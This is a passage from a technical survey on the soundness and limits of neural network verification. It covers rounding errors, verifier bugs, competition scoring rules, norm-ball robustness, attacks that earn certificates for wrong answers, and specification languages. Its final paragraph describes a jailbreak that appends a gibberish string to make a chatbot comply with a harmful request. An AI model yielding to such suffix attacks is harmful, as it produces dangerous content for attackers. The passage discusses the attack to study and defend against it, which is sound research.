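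Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits. If a pixel has the value 0 and the noise is 0.0132, the noisy pixel is 0.0132. If the pixel has the value 1, noise of −0.987 gives 0.013, and no available noise value gives 0.0132. The fourth decimal place therefore reveals something about the original pixel. A network that responds to such digits can treat noisy copies of two nearby inputs differently, but the theorem assumes this can't happen when the copies land at the same point.

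*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploits rounding in this way, with a classifier designed for the purpose. The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so nothing limits how much a tiny change in the input can affect its answer. Treating the rounding error as a tiny attack on every noisy copy, which the paper considers, therefore doesn't limit the error's effect. The possible error is very small in 32-bit arithmetic but may be noticeable in 16-bit.

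The paper instead proposes a sampling procedure intended to be sound on real computers. Such a procedure must also account for rounding errors when generating the noise. In 2012, Ilya Mironov used errors of this kind to break differential privacy, another guarantee that depends on random noise.

### Ordinary software bugs

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. These mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems.

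*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on networks trained to misclassify inputs that its designers chose in advance. Its 26 networks have 206 of these planted counterexamples, and a verifier is wrong if it reports "proved" for a problem with a planted counterexample. The counterexamples have to be hard for attacks to find, because otherwise a verifier's own preliminary attack would find them before the code being tested ran.

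Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks that are robust by design. One of their constructions uses the difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

where b is greater than c. This can never be negative, whatever the value of s. But if s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, separate intervals for the two ReLUs allow a difference as low as −0.5. By combining many such pairs, a designer can make the proof as hard as desired without changing the answer.

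Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 225 robust instances, and several wrongly reported counterexamples. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers failed when the radius was 99.9% of the critical radius. (The critical radius came from a mixed-integer solver, so these particular labels also depend on a numerical calculation.)

They found a more serious error when they set the radius slightly above the critical radius, so that the networks were not robust. A popular verifier wrongly reported that it had proved some of them robust. It had a bug in how it handled "or" conditions, which robustness problems need because any of the wrong classes could get the highest score. The developers have since fixed the bug.

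*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in the verifier Marabou, which came third in that year's competition. On the vision transformer benchmark, Marabou passed its final calculation to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. The team behind a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, discovered the problem.

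A verifier can also check itself for this sort of error. ACT, an entrant in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its own bounds.

### How the competition settles disagreements

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so answering gains a verifier points on average only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right. But the competition penalizes a false "proved" only if someone produces a counterexample. Otherwise, as Troxell and colleagues point out, it treats the property as true.

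Competition organisers need a rule for what counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right.

The two-neuron network with c = 2.00001 and a radius of 1 has a worst-case margin of 0.00001, so it is robust and "proved" is correct. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would allow the point (1.0001, 0). The margin there is −0.00019, so "violated" would also count as correct.

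In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and classify the result:

| Input | Output in the reference program | Submitter's score | Rivals that answered "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Violates the property exactly | 10 | −150 |
| Within the limits | Violates it only if a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed | 10 | No penalty |
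| Anything else | – | −150 | No penalty |

In the example, a verifier could now submit (1, 0). The margin there is 0.00001, which is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, so the verifier gets full points for a false answer. Another verifier that correctly answers "proved" also gets full points.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Requiring an exact violation would penalise verifiers whose rounding differs slightly from the reference program's, but counting near misses against other verifiers would penalise correct proofs. The reference program also rounds, so it can't determine what the exact network does. Fixing its version and hardware makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but another program could still classify some borderline inputs differently.

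### Sound rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. In the three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 then has a lower limit of 100 and an upper limit of 102. This range contains the true total of 100.8 and the totals from both orders of addition. Subtracting 100 and 0.5 leaves a margin between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier correctly reports "unknown".

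Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers based on relaxations already keep their bounds sound under rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, also does this, according to its developers in Kaulen and colleagues' report on the competition. Accounting for rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, and they are valid only for programs that calculate in the way the verifier assumes. Switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate them.

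Exact solvers that work with fractions would avoid rounding, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough for neural networks. The solvers' results would also apply only to networks run with exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supports this.

A much easier safeguard is to verify a slightly larger ball than necessary, for example ε = 0.1 when the claim is for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee a correct result, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. If nobody designed the network to deceive, the larger ball probably removes most of the borderline cases they found.

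### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof, so that users only have to trust a much simpler program that checks it. For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the proof could list the three cases from branch and bound, with a set of weights for the inequalities in each. The checker adds up the weighted inequalities and confirms that the margin is positive in every case and that the cases cover the whole square. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the weights.

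Marabou can produce such proofs for networks made of linear pieces. Its original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker, written in the Imandra language, that calculates exactly but runs more slowly.

A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier's search and rounding errors in its solver. But the proof still describes the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so it would not detect misbehavior that occurs only in a particular computing environment.

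### Verifying the program that runs

Aviation has a rule for a similar gap. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the binary instructions that the aircraft's computer executes. According to Urban and Miné, the DO-178C standard accepts results about the source code as valid for the binary only if the compilation is also certified.

CompCert is a compiler whose developers used a proof assistant to show that the binary behaves as the source code does, provided the source code has no undefined behaviour. Astrée can check that condition. Proving CompCert correct took enormous effort, but aircraft programmers can use it without extra work.

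Neural network verification has no comparable chain of guarantees in general use. Most verifiers analyse an idealised function rather than the source code of the running program. Tools that verify ordinary software could in principle analyse the code directly, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. A result from such a tool would also cover only one implementation. Zombori and colleagues write that if a parallel program can add numbers in different orders, the verifier has to cover every order that might occur.

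Developers can avoid rounding errors in addition by using a network whose weights and values are all integers. Addition is then exact in any order, as long as the totals fit in the memory allotted to them. Integer networks need different verification methods, and developers have to convert the original network without losing too much accuracy. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying integer networks than ordinary ones.

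### Proofs compared with failed attacks

For ordinary networks, rounding is a much smaller source of error than a weak attack. The natural failures that Jia and Rinard found were all at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, and CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original images, which suggests that most of those were robust by some margin. Better attacks have reduced the measured accuracy of some published defences from about 50% to almost zero. No demonstration described here suggests that rounding has distorted the certified accuracy of an honestly trained network by nearly that much.

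Bugs are a bigger concern, because a single mistake can invalidate any number of proofs and nothing limits the size of the error. But they can be fixed, and attacks help find them. If an attack succeeds on an image that a verifier has certified, either the verifier is wrong or the running program differs from the exact network. Attacks can also test the running program, including its rounding, which most proofs leave out. A developer who wants to rely on a certificate can therefore attack the certified inputs on the deployment hardware and repeat the proof with a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first.

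These precautions are weaker against a dishonest supplier, who can hide the failure from standard attacks and from every verifier that analyses only the exact network. A regulator dealing with such a supplier would need a proof about the running program, or at least control over the software and hardware that run the network.

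## Is the property that gets proved the one that matters?

A proof can be valid for the program that actually runs and still be of little use, because it covers only the specified property. For image classifiers, that property is usually that the predicted class stays the same throughout a small norm ball around an input. Whether users need this guarantee depends on what attackers can do, how large the ball is and what the input values represent.

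### Why small balls became the standard

Tightly limiting the size of a change was a convenient way to ensure that a picture still showed the same thing, so a different answer had to be a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by up to ε in some norm.

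Verification researchers settled for balls because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, usually nobody can define mathematically which inputs a network will receive in use. Most work with neural network verifiers has been about robustness, according to *Vehicle* (2022), a paper on a language for writing specifications.

A better measure of similarity is hard to find. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers an ideal distance, under which any two images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example, so finding it is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Another option is to train a second network to judge similarity, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an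 attacker could fool both networks at once.

### What attackers do instead

Gilmer's co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped to establish the usual rules. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. In the cases they did find, attackers have much more freedom:

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker must preserve | Changes available |
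|---|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match illegally | A watchable fight | Cropping, a new background, refilming a screen |
| Get spam past a filter | The advertisement | Any message or image, made from scratch |
| Hide malware | The program's harmful function | Any code that still works |
| Enter a building despite a ban | A face that guards find normal | Any convincing disguise |
| Unlock a stolen phone | Nothing | Any input at all |

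Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it is easier to knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. An ε large enough to include such shifts would also allow obvious changes.

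These are good reasons not to present a norm-ball result as evidence that a product is secure, but the result is still relevant. Someone who uploads image files can make tiny changes as well as large ones, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against that person. Mangal and colleagues therefore call robustness in the ball a minimum requirement. They acknowledge that the usual rules can also give the attacker too much control, since a real attacker may not be able to set every pixel, as when a camera photographs a physical object.

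They add that methods developed for balls can be adapted to other changes. For example, a verifier can limit the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel. This works when someone can describe the change with a few numbers, but no one can describe "any convincing disguise" that way.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

If the ball is too large, a proof of robustness can guarantee that the network misclassifies some inputs. For example, a verifier can prove that the two-neuron network with c = 2.5 gives the same answer everywhere in the square. If people would put every input with x1 above 0.8 in the other class, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong at (0.9, 0).

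Tramèr and colleagues produced such inputs for MNIST. Their program took a test digit, found the most similar training image of a different class after small rotations and shifts, and used that image to guide changes to the digit within the allowed radius. One researcher also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The researchers counted a digit's class as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

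| Images | Share whose class changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, altered by program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, altered by program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

They tried the ε = 0.4 images on a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the 100 images from the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. One would expect roughly these figures from a network that almost always keeps the original label, as its certificates require.

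The human labels also limit how high certified accuracy should be. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer inside many of these balls, so a verifier could not certify it there. The handmade images suggest that its certified accuracy would be at most about 74% at ε = 0.3 and 12% at ε = 0.4. The best networks from certified training score about 94% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Although the samples are small, some of that score seems to come from ignoring changes that alter the label a person would give.

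Adversarial training has the same effect. On the program's ε = 0.3 images whose class had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. Only about a fifth of the 100 images had changed class, so these percentages are rough. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at different radii, and agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images raised agreement, but not to the ordinary network's level.

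The problem is probably less serious for other datasets at the radii researchers normally use. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite research in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, while most papers use radii of 2/255 or 8/255. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph. That change had an ℓ2 length of 19, whereas researchers usually report smoothing results for radii up to 3. However, a much smaller change could hide a small object.

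### Certificates for the wrong answer

Unlike test set inputs, the inputs a deployed network receives don't come with correct answers. The system has only the network's answer and a certificate that nearby inputs would get the same answer.

An attacker can exploit this by moving an input out of the original ball and deep into the wrong class. In the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the centre has a critical radius of 1.25. At (3, 0) the wrong class wins by 3.5 and no change smaller than 1.75 can reverse that, so the wrong answer gets a larger certificate there than the right answer does at the centre.

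In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this to image classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes that are rough, shift the overall colour or affect red, green and blue differently, so the result often looks like soft shading. It sets no limit on the norm of the change. The attack searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. One altered ImageNet photograph got a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

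| Dataset | Noise level σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images had larger radii on average, but at the two higher noise levels on ImageNet their radii were much smaller. The attack may have been weaker there because it tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes. The wrong answers still had certificates, and a user who saw a radius of 0.64 could not tell that the image had been altered. Every certificate was true, since each image was surrounded by others with the same label.

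### The dispute over security

In 2025, Cullen and colleagues argued from results like these that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer. That could be the distance from a clean input to an adversarial one, or from an adversarial input back to the right class, so a user can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

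Mangal and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2023. Suppose a system answers only when it can prove that no change of up to ε would alter its answer. If an attacker has moved the input by at most ε, the original lies inside the verified ball and must get the same answer. The attacker has therefore achieved nothing. (The answer may still be wrong, if the network was already wrong about the original.)

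Both arguments are correct, because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues' theorem applies to an attacker who stays within ε, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer can't change in that case. The Shadow Attack goes further than ε, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Gilmer's examples suggest that in practice, usually nothing forces an attacker to stay within ε.

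Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that gives every input the same label, with the same 75% majority. Every one of its predictions can be certified, but it is useless. This is a fair warning about certificates in deployed systems, but it doesn't apply to certified accuracy on a test set. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%.

Their claim that certificates mislead users is plausible but lacks direct evidence. They support it by comparing certificates with differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising and researchers have begun to study what users expect from it. A similar study of people who rely on robustness certificates would test the claim better.

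Certificates can also help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses certified radii to skip regions where no adversarial example can exist. It often found smaller changes than other attacks did. They recommend keeping certificates secret, but this would help only against attackers who can't compute the certificates themselves, and anyone with a copy of the network can.

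Mangal and colleagues' strongest argument is that certification ends the cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. This is true for attacks inside a fixed ball, but the Shadow Attack shows that the cycle can continue outside it.

Their case for a minimum requirement also holds only if the ball is small enough. They prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and the true class never changes within ε of an image. They say standard datasets meet the first condition, which makes the second feasible. But a gap between the images in a dataset doesn't determine how people would label the images in between. Tramèr and colleagues found that the second condition fails for at least a fifth of the MNIST digits they tested at ε = 0.3.

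### Training for one property and proving another

Even researchers who agree on the ball may disagree about what should stay the same inside it. Casadio and colleagues compared four definitions that different training methods use. This table applies them to the two-neuron network at the centre of the square, measuring movement by the largest change in any score:

| Definition | Requirement everywhere in the ball | c = 2.5 | c = 1.5 |
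|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | holds | fails |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has a probability of at least 0.52 | holds | fails |
| Standard robustness | The scores move by at most δ, here 2 | holds | holds |
| Lipschitz robustness | The scores move by at most L times the change in the input, here L = 2 | holds | holds |

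With c = 1.5, the scores move by at most 2, but this is enough to change the answer. With δ = 1 instead, both networks would fail standard robustness, including the one whose answer never changes. Standard robustness therefore neither guarantees classification robustness nor follows from it. Lipschitz robustness does guarantee standard robustness with δ = ε·L, and strong classification robustness with a threshold above 0.5 guarantees ordinary classification robustness.

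Most users want classification robustness, but it is awkward to train for directly because picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing step that gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The other definitions avoid this problem.

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, each with 100 hidden ReLUs, on Fashion-MNIST and on pictures of road signs. They used the verifier Marabou to find the percentage of images for which each property held. Each pair gives the Fashion-MNIST figure first, then the one for road signs.

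| Training aimed at | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 / 3.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 / 4.5 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, training for standard robustness produced a network that met that standard on 65.8% of images but gave the correct answer throughout the ball on only 2.0%. Training for Lipschitz robustness never achieved Lipschitz robustness, yet it gave the best results on both of the other properties. Training for strong classification robustness barely helped, although that property is logically the closest to what users want.

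The percentages depend on the choice of ε, δ and L, and none of the networks came from certified training, which achieves far better classification robustness. The experiment is good evidence that a network can satisfy one definition and fail another, but not of how often this happens in practice. It also illustrates how little random testing reveals. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random points in the balls, standard robustness held at 100% of them and strong classification robustness at over 98%.

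### Writing the property down once

One way to prevent such mismatches is to write the property in a precise language and let software translate it for both training and verification. VNN-LIB, the verification competition's format for properties, was too limited for this. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The user also has to rewrite the property by hand as a description of a counterexample, because the format can only express queries about whether an input with certain features exists. A file can't refer to two networks or to a dataset, and the original format's syntax had no formal definition.

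Benchmark designers sometimes got around these limits by changing the network. One benchmark checks whether a network's plan for a power grid violates physical constraints. The constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the designers built the calculation into the network, according to Ladner and colleagues.

CAISAR and Vehicle are higher-level languages. CAISAR extends WhyML, an existing language for program verification. A user can define robustness once, apply it to a whole dataset and refer to several networks in one property. CAISAR translates the property into VNN-LIB, so it can use any leading verifier. Its types can't include the dimensions of an array, so it may miss some simple mistakes.

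Vehicle's types can include those dimensions, so its compiler can reject a specification that gives a 32 × 32 image to a network that takes 28 × 28 images before any verifier runs. Vehicle can turn a single specification into queries for a verifier, a loss function for training, and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Agda users can then combine the result about the network with proofs about the software around it. But Vehicle connects to far fewer tools than CAISAR and can't make several verifiers work together.

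A shared specification ensures that training and verification use the same property, but it doesn't ensure that the trained network has that property. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this kind of loss function as the weakest form of training for a property, so a verifier still has to check the finished network. Neither language can be used to check whether the user chose a sensible property or radius.

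VNN-LIB 2.0, released for the 2026 competition, removes several of the old limits. It has a formal grammar and strict types, and it allows nonlinear formulas, as well as properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. A user can now specify that a larger input must always give a larger output, which involves comparing two runs.

VNN-LIB 2.0 had a modest effect in its first year. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both the new format and the old one, so programs could fall back on the old version when they didn't support something in the new one. Only four benchmarks, all in a secondary track, required the new format. These contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems, including one set about monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks and another with nonlinear conditions for cruise control.

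### The embedding gap

A verifier proves properties of lists of numbers, but users care about the things those numbers represent, such as aircraft, road signs or answers on a form. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Suppose a program divides a car's speed in kilometres per hour by 200 before passing it to a network, and a verifier proves that the network brakes for every input above 0.5, which corresponds to speeds above 100 km/h. If someone later changes the program to supply miles per hour, the proof still holds for the network, but the network may not brake until the car reaches about 160 km/h.

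A program might encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. A verifier could check the two values separately, but the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no input, so verifiers usually allow every value between 0 and 1. A proof over the whole range holds for both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither, so this shortcut can make a safe system look unsafe.

A complete argument has three parts. The first is a proof about the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and most verifiers address only this part. The second is a proof that this result, together with the program's conversions into and out of numbers, gives the right behaviour for real objects. The third is a proof that the larger system is safe as a result. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no language except Vehicle that tried to support the second part.

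Nobody can write an exact formula for turning a physical state into a camera image, because it would have to describe how any scene looks to the camera. Some researchers use another neural network instead. In one competition benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark places an image generator in front of this controller, and the two are verified together. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variation in the surroundings, so a verifier can check a property about where the aircraft is instead of about pixels. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

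### Certified claims for language models

The embedding gap is especially wide for text. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and a verifier can define a ball around that list. But most points in the ball correspond to no word, and the ball may leave out a synonym or include a word that reverses the meaning.

Another option is to measure distance in edits, and Cullen and colleagues cite certificates of this kind for sequence classifiers. Such a certificate covers changes that someone could really type, but even at the smallest radius it has the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with digits. Deleting one word turns "the film was not good" into "the film was good". If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence negative and is certified for every one-word edit, it must also label the second negative, which is wrong.

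In 2026, most certified claims about language still concerned small classifiers. The only text benchmark in the competition's main track, safeNLP, uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers, while large language models have billions of parameters. The attention mechanism in standard transformers has no limit on how steeply its outputs can change. Mangal and colleagues suggest that transformers designed with such a limit might one day allow some guarantees for large models.

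Even a guarantee of that kind would not cover some of the best-known attacks. Mangal and colleagues describe an attack that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request by adding a string of gibberish to the end. The attacker doesn't need the request to look normal and can make the string as long as necessary, so a certificate for small changes would not rule out the attack. Verification would also require a precise definition of a harmful answer, which is much harder to write than a condition on which class has the highest score.
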